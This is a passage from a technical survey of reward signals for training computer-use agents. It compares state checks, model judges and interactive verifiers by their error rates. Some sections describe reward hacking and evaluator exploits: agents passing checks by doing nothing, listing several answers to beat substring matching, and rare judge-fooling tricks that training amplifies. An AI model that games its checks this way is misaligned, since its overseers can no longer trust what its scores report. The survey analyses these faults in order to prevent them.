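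The process score also avoids counting one mistake several times. In one task, the agent had to list the members of two boy bands, find the one with the longest surname and report his net worth. It chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick. The verifier marked that choice as wrong but still gave credit for looking up Timberlake's net worth correctly. If the three steps carried equal points, the process score would be 0.67, even though the outcome is a failure.

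Finally, a separate pass looks for side effects, because a rubric written in advance can't list everything an agent might do wrong. One user asked only for a comparison of delivery costs for a car part, but the agent put the part in the shopping cart. Such an action almost always makes the outcome a failure, but deducts only some of the points from the process score.

The verifier needs many more model calls than OpenWebRL's single verdict. A rollout with 47 screenshots needed about 65 calls, most of which can run at the same time. Rosset and colleagues compared the verifier with human labels and with other judges, but did not train an agent on its scores.

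### The test against human labels

The first test set has 140 rollouts labelled by Microsoft's own experts. The second has 106 rollouts on Online-Mind2Web tasks, labelled by annotators whom the company Browserbase managed. Microsoft's small web agent, Fara-7B, produced all of them. Rosset and colleagues compared the Universal Verifier with the WebVoyager judge and with WebJudge, a later design that selects relevant screenshots. Here, the false positive rate is the share of failed rollouts that the judge passed, and the false negative rate is the share of successful ones that it rejected:

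| Judge | Model | False positives (140 / 106) | False negatives (140 / 106) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% / 60% | 24% / 12% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% / 28% | 44% / 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% / 40% | 33% / 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% / 26% | 57% / 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% / 8% | 32% / 31% |

The Universal Verifier's false positive rates of 1% and 8% are usually compared with the WebVoyager judge's 45% and 60%. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of the design, because the Universal Verifier also uses a newer model. With the same model, the WebVoyager judge's rates fall to 10% and 28%, which are still much higher than the Universal Verifier's. The 8% figure is better evidence than the 1% figure, because the 1% comes from the 140 rollouts that the developers used to measure their progress while they improved the verifier.

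A judge with a low false positive rate can still give many false rewards when success is rare. The published figures imply that only about one in six of the 106 rollouts succeeded. As a result, roughly four in ten of the rollouts that the Universal Verifier passed were failures according to the annotators, as were nearly eight in ten of those that the WebVoyager judge with GPT-4o passed.

That judge also produced OpenWebRL's WebVoyager score, so the 74.1% is probably too high. When Rosset and colleagues rescored other agents' WebVoyager rollouts with their own verifier, GPT-5's success rate fell from 90.6% to 71.0% and Fara-7B's from 74.6% to 37.9%. OpenWebRL's improvement is more trustworthy than its absolute score because the improvement appeared on three tests with different judging methods.

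### Where people disagree about success

To compare the verifier with people, Rosset and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On the 106 rollouts, the verifier's outcome verdicts matched the human labels 88% of the time. But most of the rollouts were failures, so two scorers who often answered "failure" would agree about 71% of the time by chance, and κ was only 0.58. The human annotators' κ with each other was between 0.53 and 0.57, so by this measure the verifier agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

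This result depends partly on when the annotators gave their verdicts. They judged each rollout before and after seeing the verifier's reasoning, and agreement between individual annotators and the verifier rose from 0.39 to 0.63. Of the 34 outcome verdicts that changed, 31 went from success to failure, in agreement with the verifier.

Some of these changes corrected oversights. One annotator had marked a search for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions as successful because the agent had set the right filters, but the verifier's output identified a cheaper car in the same results. People may also defer to a detailed explanation, though, and the test can't separate the two effects.

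Disagreement between people also limits how well any signal can score. The two annotators initially gave opposite outcome verdicts on 22 of the 106 rollouts. A judge or a program can match only one annotator on each of those 22, so its average agreement with the two can't exceed (84 + 11) / 106, or 89.6%.

Seeing the verifier's reasoning resolved only a few of these disputes, and the annotators still disagreed on 18 outcomes. People can apply different standards to the same screenshots. If a user asks for a table booked through Resy and the agent books the same table through OpenTable, one person may see a success and another a broken instruction. Rosset and colleagues had to choose a rule, and they put the user's main purpose first. They accept a different booking site unless the user insisted on one, and they accept rounding $5.95 to $6, but they don't accept an unrequested purchase.

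A state check requires the same choice, because its author has to decide whether an OpenTable booking counts as success. The resulting reward is objective only given that definition of success, and the user might have chosen a different one.

Difficult cases remain hard for a model to judge even when people agree on a standard. For OSReward, three people labelled each of 1,019 rollouts, and two senior reviewers discussed any disagreements until they reached a verdict. Sun and colleagues then built a set of 284 hard cases, mostly from the disputed rollouts, and tested 27 models as judges on it. The best model agreed with the settled verdicts less than 70% of the time, and the average was 52%. The most common mistake was to accept a failed rollout in which the agent had declared success.

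## The case for verifiers that inspect the live environment, and for mixed rewards

State checks need a script for each task, and judges that only read the record of a rollout miss whatever the screenshots leave out. An interactive verifier is a model judge that also operates the software after the rollout, so it can look for the missing evidence. For the delivery-address task, it could reload the order page as a customer would and read the saved address, without needing access to the shop's database.

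### ProRe and VAGEN

*ProRe* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) divides this work between two models. A general language model, the reasoner, reads the request and writes a probing task. If the agent had to take two photos, the probing task is to find the new photos in the gallery. A second model, specialised in operating phones, carries out the probing task in the environment that the agent left behind. It summarises what it found and what the agent did as short claims, and the reasoner compares the two sets before giving a verdict.

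ProRe relies on checking a task being easier than doing it. The checker only has to reach the right page, while the agent has to get a whole sequence of steps right. On AndroidWorld, the same model completed 66.7% of the probing tasks, in 6.2 steps on average, but only 53.6% of the original tasks, in 14.7 steps. A third of the probes still failed, so the reasoner sometimes had to decide without the evidence it had requested. Even so, ProRe's verdicts matched the benchmarks' own scores 93.7% of the time, compared with 88.4% for the best judge that only read the record of the agent's run. Dai and colleagues did not train an agent on these verdicts, leaving that to future work.

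Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, argue that ProRe probes too much and makes too little use of the rollout itself. Its reasoner also writes probing tasks without seeing the rollout or the environment, so it can ask for something that doesn't exist. Their own system, VAGEN, uses a single verifier that looks at cheap evidence first and stops when it has enough:

1. It reads the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions. The summary omits the agent's plans, which may contain mistakes.
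2. If the result is unclear, it opens earlier screenshots of its choice.
3. If they don't settle the matter, it inspects the software by running commands or Python code, or by clicking and typing.

On 361 desktop tasks attempted by Claude Sonnet 4.5, VAGEN matched human labels 92.9% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ProRe, and used about half as many screenshots. Access to the graphical interface helped more than access to commands and code. VAGEN's agreement with the test scripts fell from 83.1% to 79.4% without the interface, but only to 82.0% without commands and code.

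### Training on an interactive verifier's verdicts

To compare reward sources, Cui and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter agent, UI-TARS-1.5, several times with GRPO. Each run used the same 6,000 generated desktop tasks, with 16 rollouts per task, and only the source of the reward differed:

| Reward source | Score on OSWorld-Verified |
|---|---|
| None (original agent) | 22.4% |
| ProRe | 30.5% |
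| VAGEN | 34.3% |

Judges that only read the record also improved the agent, but by less than ProRe did. The 3.8-point gap between ProRe and VAGEN is about 14 tasks. All the rewards in this comparison came from models, so it doesn't show what an agent loses by training without scripts.

The verifier in *Interactive Reward Agent* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) turns the request into a list of conditions and looks for evidence of each one, using commands, tools that read documents, and the graphical interface. The reward is the share of conditions for which it finds explicit evidence. An agent trained on OSWorld tasks with the benchmark's own scripts as the reward completed 34.9% of OSWorld, and one trained on the same tasks with the verifier as the reward completed 34.0%. A third agent, trained on generated tasks that had no scripts, completed 33.5%. The rewards worked about equally well,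 but the comparison leaves out the agent's score before training, so it doesn't show how much the agents learned from them.

Small differences between single training runs are weak evidence. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) repeated their runs and found that the results depended heavily on which rollouts were in the training data, and also varied between otherwise identical runs. They estimate that, if other experiments vary as much as theirs, a single-run improvement of the size usually published would have the wrong sign about a third of the time. VAGEN's gain of 11.9 points over the original agent is therefore more convincing than its 3.8-point lead over ProRe, and the three scores from Shi and colleagues are too close to rank.

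Sahu and Pandey also kept the model that guided training separate from the final test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the agent's steps and suggested corrections during training, while a program that read the database graded the results. On an imitation of LinkedIn, the original agent kept sending connection requests with an empty note because it mistakenly treated the note as already typed. It failed all 15 attempts, while the trained agent succeeded in 8 of 20. Because Claude had no part in the grading, this gain cannot come from learning to produce steps that Claude rates highly.

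### VeriCUA: learning what to check and when to stop

VAGEN and ProRe rely on prompts to tell a model how to verify a task. *VeriCUA*, published in October 2026, instead trains the verifier by reinforcement learning. The verifier consists of a judge and a probe. The judge is a small trainable model that writes three to five checks and marks each one as satisfied, violated or unresolved. The verdict is success if all are satisfied and failure if any is violated. Otherwise, the judge sends the unresolved checks to the probe, a GUI agent that inspects the software and reports back. The probe gets at most two rounds of 15 steps each. It is frozen during training, so any improvement comes from the judge.

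The wording of a check can determine whether the probe finds the evidence. In one task, the agent had to disable a presentation program's Presenter Console. An untrained judge wrote a check that specified only that the console be off, and the probe searched for nine steps without finding the setting. The trained judge's check also named the menu path, Tools and then Options, and the probe found the setting in two steps. Checking should also stop once the evidence is sufficient. If every slide must have notes, one slide without notes proves failure, but GPT-5.4 wrote a check that called for comparing all the slides, and it never reached a verdict.

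The judge learns from this reward, which depends on whether its verdict matches that of the task's script:

| Verdict | Without the probe | With the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Incorrect | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Unresolved or invalid | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Suppose the judge's verdict from the screenshots alone would be right with probability p. Its expected reward without probing is p − 0.7 × (1 − p) = 1.7p − 0.7. If the probe would make the verdict certain, the reward for using it is 0.7, so it is worth using whenever p is below 1.4 / 1.7, or 82%. But because errors after probing carry a smaller penalty, the judge gets a higher expected reward by probing when p is below 57%, even if the probe reveals no new information.

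### One attempt per end state

The system can reset the agent's environment for each rollout that GRPO compares, but the verifier starts from the state that one rollout left behind. Repeating the agent's actions may not reproduce that state. A matching screenshot can't confirm that it has, because identical screens may hide different unsaved edits. The first verification attempt can also change the state that the next one starts from.

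VeriCUA therefore judges each end state once and compares the reward with those for other end states in the same batch. This comparison is less precise because some end states are easier to judge than others. It also cannot show whether a correct verdict needed the probe, so the reward itself has to favour correct verdicts reached without it.

The limit is partly practical, because a snapshot of the virtual machine could preserve the end state, but Cui and colleagues consider snapshots too slow and too large to store. Instead, they ran several checks one after another on the same end state, told the verifier not to change anything important, and took a majority vote. Results were only slightly worse without that instruction, which suggests that most checks leave the decisive evidence intact.

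Shi and colleagues' experiments are less reassuring. They ran each task's script after the verifier had finished. The scripts passed 171 of 321 end states after judges that only read screenshots, but 152 after the interactive verifier using GPT-5.5. Differences between replays of the same rollout may explain some of this gap, but the verifier may also have altered some correct results. A change made after the verifier has gathered its evidence is harmless in a disposable virtual machine, but it could affect a real customer's order.

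### What VeriCUA gained

The VeriCUA experiments measured how often each judge agreed with the scripts on desktop, phone and web tasks. The first three judges here worked from prompts alone:

| Judge | OSWorld | MobileWorld | WebArena-Verified | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 81.9% | 64.0% | 58.5% | 68.1% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 75.9% | 74.0% | 59.0% | 69.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 73.7% | 73.5% | 61.5% | 69.6% |
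| Qwen3-VL-4B, trained | 82.0% | 77.5% | 62.8% | 74.1% |

A larger model did not help on average, since all three prompted judges agreed with the scripts 68% to 70% of the time. The trained judge learned only from OSWorld tasks, where it did no better than GPT-5.4. Its advantage over GPT-5.4 came from phone and web tasks, but its web verdicts still disagreed with the scripts more than a third of the time.

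The researchers then used the trained judge's verdicts to train a 4-billion-parameter agent on 206 desktop tasks that each involve one application. The share of tasks that the agent solved at least once in four attempts rose from 43.9% to 47.1% overall, or nine more tasks out of 280. On 74 held-out tasks that involve several applications, it rose from 17.6% to 23.0%, or four more tasks. With the untrained version of the same judge, the overall figure was 45.7%, four fewer tasks than with the trained judge. These gains are consistent with the trained judge providing a better reward, but they are too small to establish that it does.

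During this training, the judge called the probe only 4.28% of the time, so it based most rewards on the record alone, without inspecting the software. The agent was weak, so many of its failures may have been obvious from the screenshots. The reward table also discourages probing when the judge is fairly confident. The experiment is therefore better evidence for training a judge than for live inspection.

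### Scripts as the standard of truth

VeriCUA still needs state checks. Its training began with about 1,270 examples from Kimi-K2.6 whose verdicts all matched a script's. Scripts then supplied the judge's reward and the correct answers for its final test. Its 74% therefore measures agreement with scripts, and if a script is wrong, the judge is rewarded for making the same mistake.

Cui and colleagues had two people review the Claude Sonnet 4.5 rollouts that OSWorld-Verified's scripts had failed. Both reviewers considered 34 of them successful. In one, the agent had to rename a photo after the mountain it showed. It chose "Mount Huashan.jpg", but the script accepted only other versions of the name, such as "Mount Hua.jpg". A judge trained to agree with this script would lose reward for correctly accepting the agent's answer.

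VeriCUA can reduce the number of scripts developers need to write. Its judge learned from 280 desktop tasks and then scored phone and web tasks, where scripts served only to test it. If this transfer holds for other software, developers could write careful checks for a few hundred tasks and use the trained verifier on many more. They would still need some scripts for each new kind of software to measure the verifier's error rate.

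### Giving the judge a picture of the goal

Another way to help a judge is to show it what success looks like, as *GSAR* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does with a goal-state anchor. To make the anchor, GPT-4o first performs the task, and a filter removes failed attempts. A model then picks out the important elements in the final screenshot, and the system draws boxes around them. During training, the judge compares this marked screenshot with the agent's current screen and also reads the agent's past actions.

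Qwen3-VL-32B judged recorded phone rollouts with 76.8% accuracy without a goal screenshot, 90.5% with an unmarked one, and 92.1% with one marked with boxes. Most of the improvement therefore came from giving the judge an example of the right result.

Zhang and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter agent on 42 AndroidWorld tasks and tested it on the full set of 116. Its score rose from 26.7% to 30.2% with the anchored judge (about four more tasks) and to 32.8% with the benchmark's own scripts (about seven more). The gain with the judge was over half the gain with the scripts, but the experiment was small.

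An anchor shows only one acceptable result, so the judge may reject a different but equally good one. An anchor also can't show a result that isn't visible. For example, a screenshot taken after a deletion has no element to put a box around. An interactive verifier could search for the deleted item instead.

### Milestones

A long task can fail at the last step after dozens of correct ones, so milestone rewards give credit for partial progress. In *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents*, Zheng, Mo and colleagues (2026) derive the milestones from the agent's own successful rollouts. GPT-4o lists the key steps in a rollout, such as clicking the search button, and updates the list when the agent finds a better route.

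A smaller language model then compares a description of each action with the next milestone. If the similarity exceeds 0.75, the agent earns credit and moves to the following milestone. The agent must reach the milestones in order, so it cannot earn the same credit repeatedly.

In a successful rollout, only the steps that reach a milestone receive this extra credit, so pointless clicks receive none. In a failed rollout where the agent reached k of K milestones, every step receives k / K, and a step that reaches a milestone receives up to 0.5 more. The milestone reward has a weight of 0.3, which shrinks by 1% per training epoch. The reward for completing the task remains in place throughout.

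These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter agent that trained on AndroidWorld. MobileMiniWob++ is a separate set of short tasks:

| Reward | AndroidWorld | MobileMiniWob++ |
|---|---|---|
| None (original agent) | 32.8% | 57.6% |
| Outcome only | 39.7% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4o scores every step | 36.2% | 58.8% |
| Outcome and milestones | 44.0% | 61.1% |

Adding milestone rewards to the outcome reward raised the AndroidWorld score by 4.3 points, or about five tasks. The larger gain on MobileMiniWob++ suggests that milestones also helped the agent retain skills that training on the outcome reward alone had weakened.

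Zheng and colleagues call these milestones verifiable, but the program compares two pieces of text and does not inspect the software. An action described as "click Save" can match even if the application never saves the file. The matching was correct on 81.3% of 500 labelled test pairs. Milestones based on state checks, like the separate checks for each Zotero collection, would be stronger evidence of progress, but a person or program would have to write them.

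### When extra rewards preserve the goal

Hu and colleagues describe the ideal reward as a score for completing the task plus a denser signal of progress. They warn that sparse rewards make learning harder, while overly dense ones encourage reward hacking, in which the agent learns to collect the extra reward instead of finishing the task.

One safeguard is to reward every success more than any failure. In the milestone system, which uses a milestone weight of 0.3, a step in a failed rollout can earn at most 0.3 × (1 + 0.5) = 0.45. If each step in a successful rollout earns 1 for the outcome, success always earns more. With a weight of 0.9, a failed step could earn up to 1.35, so a nearly complete failure could score higher than a success. Zheng and colleagues found that performance declined at that weight, probably because the milestones had begun to outweigh the final goal.

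This safeguard isn't enough when success is uncertain. Suppose one strategy never finishes the task but always earns 0.6 for partial progress, while a riskier one earns 1 for finishing half the time and nothing otherwise. The riskier strategy averages only 0.5, so training favours the one that never finishes. If partial progress earned at most 0.1, training would favour the riskier strategy.

More generally, if success earns 1 and the extra reward for a whole rollout is between 0 and w, an agent that maximises the total has a success rate at most w below the best achievable rate, because the extra reward can't make up for a larger loss. A cap of 0.1 therefore limits the loss to ten percentage points. This limit applies to average reward. When every rollout in a group fails, GRPO's division by the standard deviation can still magnify a tiny bonus, as it does with format rewards, so the bonus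 needs to track real progress.

Another method leaves the best strategy unchanged whatever the size of the bonus. Give each state a progress score Φ, and reward the change in that score at every step:

bonus at step t = Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)

Without discounting, the bonuses sum to the final score minus the initial one, because the intermediate scores cancel. If Φ is zero at the end of every rollout, all rollouts from the same start receive the same total bonus, and an agent that makes progress and then gives up loses the bonus it earned for that progress. But the standard form of GRPO uses only each rollout's total reward, so this bonus would have no effect on the advantages. It helps only in algorithms that assign credit to individual steps.

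### Adding a judge to a state check

A model judge can also cover the parts of a task that a program can't check. For a chart, a state check can compare the values while the judge looks at whether the labels are readable. The effect of the judge depends on how the developer combines the two scores, S for the state check and Q for the judge:

| Result | S | Q | Average of S and Q | S × Q | S × (0.5 + 0.5Q) |
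|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right values, readable labels | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right values, unreadable labels | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Wrong values, readable labels | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Averaging the scores gives an attractive chart with wrong values the same reward as an accurate one with bad labels. Multiplying them prevents this, because a result that fails the state check then earns nothing. But a correct chart also earns nothing if the judge wrongly rejects its labels. The last formula limits that loss to half the reward while still giving nothing for wrong values. It suits tasks where accurate values are useful even if the labels are poor. The product is better if the user can't use the chart without readable labels.

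## Which signal is right more often?

On tasks that a program can check, a tested and repaired state check agrees with people more often than a model judge does. A newly written check has a much smaller lead. Checks more often reject correct work, while judges more often accept failed work. Most of the evidence measures agreement with human labels, which contain errors too.

### Scoring the same rollouts both ways

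In their tests of OpenComputer, Wei and colleagues sent 120 completed rollouts to human annotators. They then scored the same rollouts with the repaired state checks and with a model judge, using the same checklist for both. The judge read the agent's reasoning and actions to find the steps most likely to contain evidence, examined the screenshots from those steps, and could retrieve more.

| Signal | Agreement with people on whole tasks | Agreement on checklist items |
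|---|---|---|
| Repaired state check | 113 of 120 (94%) | 97.3% |
| Model judge | 95 of 120 (79%) | 92.2% |

Each task has several checks, and an error on one can change the verdict on the whole task, so a five-point gap on single checks can become a 15-point gap on tasks.

The judge typically missed errors that are tiny on the screen. In one spreadsheet task, the agent had to enter "alpha" and "beta" in two adjacent cells but typed both into one. The sheet looks almost right in a screenshot, especially if the grid lines are thin or the image has been shrunk. The state check reads the workbook and finds the second cell empty. Terminal tasks cause a similar problem because the error message may have scrolled out of view.

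The choice of tasks favours state checks, because Wei and colleagues had already excluded the 17 tasks that needed a visual judgment. A program could check every criterion in the rest, so the result doesn't show which signal is better for judging the layout of a diagram. The judge also saw only the record of the rollout, whereas an interactive verifier could have clicked on the cell.

### How accurate new checks are

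The state checks agreed with people on about 102 rollouts (85.2%) before the checks were repaired and on 113 afterward. They led the judge by only about seven rollouts before the repairs, so most of their final lead came from the repairs.

The count of 76 checking faults in the 450 calibration rollouts is an estimate, because a language model classified whether the check or the agent was at fault. Most were easy to fix, and the system repaired 47 in one round.

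A second measurement comes from *ScaleCUA*, a July 2026 paper on generating tasks and checks automatically, which shares its name with the 2025 project behind WebArena-Lite-v2. Experts reviewed 160 rollouts, ten from each application area in OSWorld and in ScienceBoard, a suite of tasks in scientific software. The machine-written checks agreed with the experts on 82.5% of the rollouts overall and 78.0% of those from OSWorld. In both projects, about one verdict in six or seven was wrong, even though the checks had passed automatic tests. A developer who generates thousands of checks and trains on them without further repair should expect an error rate closer to this than to the 6% of OpenComputer's repaired checks.

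### Correct work that checks reject

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* re-examined 150 public rollouts that five test suites had scored as failures. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet labelled every rollout. Two groups of people then independently labelled 104 of them, including all 74 on which the models had disagreed about the verdict or the cause of the failure. The labels for the other 46 rely only on the two models' agreement.

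| Test suite | Failures reviewed | Evaluator rejected a success | Task was broken | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |
| All | 150 | 16 (10.7%) | 7 (4.7%) | 15.3% |

The broken tasks were impossible to complete. AssistantBench contains questions about the open web, and some of its rollouts ran into CAPTCHAs or search engines that didn't work. One OSWorld task required the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery.

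Both WorkArena and OSWorld read stored state, but only OSWorld's checks rejected correct work in this sample. One likely reason is that WorkArena's tasks fill in defined fields of a record, while people can edit a document correctly in many ways. The samples are small, though, and finding no errors in 24 failures is compatible with a true rate of up to about 12%. The overall figure of 15.3% has a 95% confidence interval of 10.4% to 22.0%, and it also depends on who labels the rollouts. On the 104 rollouts that everyone labelled, the share of wrong verdicts ranged from 7.7% with one model's labels to 20.2% with those of one group of people.

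Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, reviewed a single suite more thoroughly. They ran GPT-5.5 on all 165 tasks in four settings, which varied the step limit and whether the agent received written guidance on how to do the task. They then reviewed every failure and changed a verdict only if the evidence showed that the agent had met the request. They did not accept the agent's own claims as proof.

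| Setting | Passed by WebArena's evaluator | Successes after review | Successes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 steps | 49 | 58 | 9 |
| 15 steps, with guidance | 49 | 61 | 12 |
| 25 steps | 43 | 57 | 14 |
| 25 steps, with guidance | 51 | 63 | 12 |

The evaluator missed between 16% and 25% of the successes, often because it rejected a correct answer in an unexpected format. These errors also distorted the comparison between settings. Without guidance, the agent seemed to complete six fewer tasks when the limit was raised from 15 to 25 steps, but after the review the difference was only one task.

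Neither audit can measure false positives, because the researchers examined only failures. A faulty check that passed every rollout would leave no failures to review, so this kind of audit would miss it.

Cui and colleagues reviewed every Claude Sonnet 4.5 rollout that OSWorld-Verified's scripts had passed and found no false positives. Among the rollouts that the scripts had failed, both reviewers agreed that 34 were successes. There were 361 tasks, so the scripts understated the agent's success rate by about nine percentage points. This is good evidence that the repaired scripts are strict, but it comes from one agent that had not been trained to exploit them.

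### Failed work that checks accept

Other state checks do pass failed work. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks in tau-bench and 6% of the retail tasks. The tasks it passes ask for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, so the check counts an unchanged database as success. On the airline tasks, the idle agent outscored one built on GPT-4o, which completed 35%.

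The agents in tau-bench call software tools instead of using a screen, but any state check that expects no change can have this fault. Zhu and colleagues found a similar fault in WebArena, where the model that scores impossible tasks accepted an empty reply. WebArena's substring matching also ignores extra text, so an agent can list several possible answers and pass if one is right. Zhu and colleagues estimated that WebArena overstated agents' performance by 1.4% to 5.2%.

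Searching a check's code directly for faults turns up many more loose conditions. *Veritas* (2026) audited the official checks for 82 tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a suite of difficult professional tasks. A language model read each check and wrote results designed to expose its faults, and a second model tried to refute each finding. In 27 tasks, running the check confirmed that it accepted a wrong result or rejected a correct one. Of the 158 findings that the second model did not refute, 91 made a check too lenient and 29 made one too strict. One lenient check, on a list of genes, did not penalise wrongly included ones.

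Cui and colleagues found no false positives in their review, but they examined the results that one agent had produced, whereas *Veritas* looked for wrong results that a check would accept. A loose condition causes no false positives until an agent produces a result that exploits it. A low false positive rate for one agent therefore doesn't guarantee a low rate for another, or for the same agent after training.

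### What repair changed in WebArena and OSWorld

The repairs in WebArena-Verified reduced false negatives by about 11% for the one agent its developers tested, as they report in *WebArena Verified*.

Some of these repairs clarify the request as well as the check. One task originally asked for the "full address" of every US international airport within 60 km of Niagara Falls by road. ServiceNow's *Data Schema Changes* describes an agent that replied with a sentence giving the street, town, county and ZIP code of Buffalo's airport. The revised task asks for only the name, state and ZIP code, in separate fields. The revision would also expose a real error in the reply, which left out the second airport that the reference answer requires.

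WebArena-Verified also prevents some false positives by requiring a structured answer. The original URL check could pass an agent that ran out of steps while it happened to be on the right page.

OSWorld's developers spent over 400 hours on four rounds of checks before its release in 2024. Users still reported about 300 problems, which a team of about ten people spent roughly two months fixing. XLANG Lab concluded that "providing reliable rewards consumes more human resources than we imagined". Some faults came from changes to live websites. Zhu and colleagues found that such changes had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks, lowering one agent's score on that section by 28 percentage points.

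Many of the other faults were checks that rejected correct solutions the authors had not anticipated. One task asked the agent to join two data files but didn't specify what to do with the second file's header row. Another asked for double spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document, but the check didn't allow for both ways of treating the blank line between them. The team usually made the check accept more solutions instead of changing the instruction.

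The repairs did not remove all the errors. The eight rejected successes in the July 2026 audit and the 34 that Cui and colleagues found all come from OSWorld-Verified, the repaired version. Most of the repair work went into tasks that people had already written and reviewed by hand, which suggests that writing and reviewing tasks carefully is not enough to make their checks reliable.

### How model judges err

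*AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) compared programmatic rules and model judges with expert labels on 1,302 web rollouts. The rules had a precision of 83.8%, so about one in six of the rollouts they passed had failed. Their recall was 55.9%. For every 100 real successes, they would pass about 56, along with about 11 failures, and so count about 67 successes instead of 100.

None of the judges in the paper had a precision above 70%, but they recognised more of the real successes than the rules did. As a result, the rules tended to understate agents' success rates and the judges tended to overstate them. WebJudge, a later entry on the test's leaderboard, which is maintained by the university research group McGill NLP, has a precision of 73.7%, still ten points below the rules.

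These results are for the judges and rules of early 2025, before the repairs to WebArena. Judges have since improved, and at least one, Microsoft's Universal Verifier, has the opposite bias, rejecting successes much more often than it accepts failures.

Judges can also match people closely when the evidence is visible. In *WindowsWorld* (2026), a suite of professional tasks on Windows, a model judge's final verdicts on 100 tasks had a Cohen's kappa of 0.83 with the consensus of two annotators. The judge gave false positives when an action seemed to succeed but another window hid the actual result, and false negatives when the agent reached the right state briefly and then minimised the window. But the annotators worked from the same record as the judge, so an error that never appeared in a screenshot could have misled them too.

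In one case from *VeriCUA*, the user asked for a single video and the agent recorded three. Two judges that read only the record of the rollout passed it, but the application's media library contained all three clips. In another case, both judges failed the rollout even though the application's database showed that the agent had put a playback queue in the right order. Missing evidence can therefore lead a judge to pass a failed rollout or fail a successful one.

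The experts' labels are also imperfect. Rosset and colleagues report that AgentRewardBench's annotators agreed with each other 89.3% of the time. Experts who re-examined 30 rollouts labelled as successes found that eight of the labels were wrong. When a rule correctly fails a mislabelled rollout, the result counts as a false negative, so label errors may explain some of the rules' low recall.

### The answer depends on how often the agent succeeds

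Because the two signals tend to make different errors, which one is right more often can change as an agent improves. Suppose a state check rejects 20% of successful rollouts and accepts 2% of failed ones, while a model judge rejects 5% of successes and accepts 20% of failures. These rates are only illustrative, but they follow the pattern that Lù and colleagues found. For 100 rollouts, they give:

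| Real successes | Wrong verdicts from the check | Wrong verdicts from the judge | Share of the check's failures that are really successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.8 | 18.5 | 2% |
| 50 | 11.0 | 12.5 | 17% |
| 90 | 18.2 | 6.5 | 65% |

With these rates, the check is right more often than the judge until the agent succeeds on about 55% of its attempts, after which the judge is. The last column shows why audits of different agents can give very different results for the same check. The check rejects 20% of successes for every agent, but a stronger agent has fewer real failures, so wrongly rejected successes make up a larger share of all rejections.

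Some test scores are now above 80% or 90%, and overly strict checks may account for many of the remaining failures. The total number of errors is less useful for judging a check used in training, because a false positive on a task the agent rarely solves does more harm than a false negative.

### What an independent test would need

None of these studies compares repaired state checks, current judges and interactive verifiers on the same rollouts from both live sites and replicas. Such a comparison would need human labels for large random samples of both passes and failures from each signal. If reviewers found no errors in 300 passes, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all passes were false, but with only 30 passes, the limit would be about 10%.

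The people labelling the rollouts would also need more evidence than the judge had. On a replica environment, they could open the saved files and query the database. On a live site, they could use a test account to confirm an order or a changed setting. They would also need the full set of screenshots. Without the screenshots, one of the two models in the July 2026 audit detected 8 rejected successes instead of 14, and the other detected 6 instead of 10. The labellers should not see any signal's verdict before giving their own.

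Ambiguous cases need a separate category. When Sun and colleagues built their set of 1,019 labelled rollouts, they discarded 109 others for quality problems and corrected 18 wrong labels. This made the labels cleaner, but if the discarded rollouts were harder to score, every judge will look more accurate than it would be in training.

Finally, the test should include the same tasks on a live site and its replica. State checks that query a database can run only on the replica, but the judge and the interactive verifier can run on both. If their error rates are similar on both, developers can measure a judge against reliable state checks on replicas and then use it on live sites with a known error rate. If the rates differ, developers would need human labels from the live sites.

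## What happens when the agent optimises against the signal

A test on a fixed set of rollouts measures a signal's accuracy only for the behaviour in that set, and training changes that behaviour. Each update makes highly scored actions more common, even when the score is wrong, so exploiting a rare scoring error can become the agent's usual way of earning reward.

Suppose one rollout in 1,000 contains a trick that makes a judge pass a failed task. Reviewers who check 300 random rollouts have a 74% chance of seeing no examples (0.999³⁰⁰ = 0.74). A training run with 43,200 verdicts, like OpenWebRL's, would include about 43 examples even if the trick stayed that rare. It would probably become more common, because training reinforces it each time.

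### How one error affects a group

With GRPO, a wrong verdict changes the advantages of the whole group:

| Group of eight rollouts | Verdicts | Accepted successes | Rejected successes | Accepted failures | Rejected failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 failures | All correct | none | none | none | 0 |
| | One failure accepted | none | none | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 successes, 6 failures | All correct | +1.73 | none | none | −0.58 |
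| | One success rejected | +2.65 | −0.38 | none | −0.38 |
| | One failure accepted | +1.29 | none | +1.29 | −0.77 |

When a check rejects one of two successful rollouts, the two may be almost identical. In the delivery-address task, one rollout might save "12 Mill Lane" and the other "12 Mill Ln". Training strongly reinforces the first and treats the second the same as the six real failures. The agent learns to write "Lane", which does no harm.

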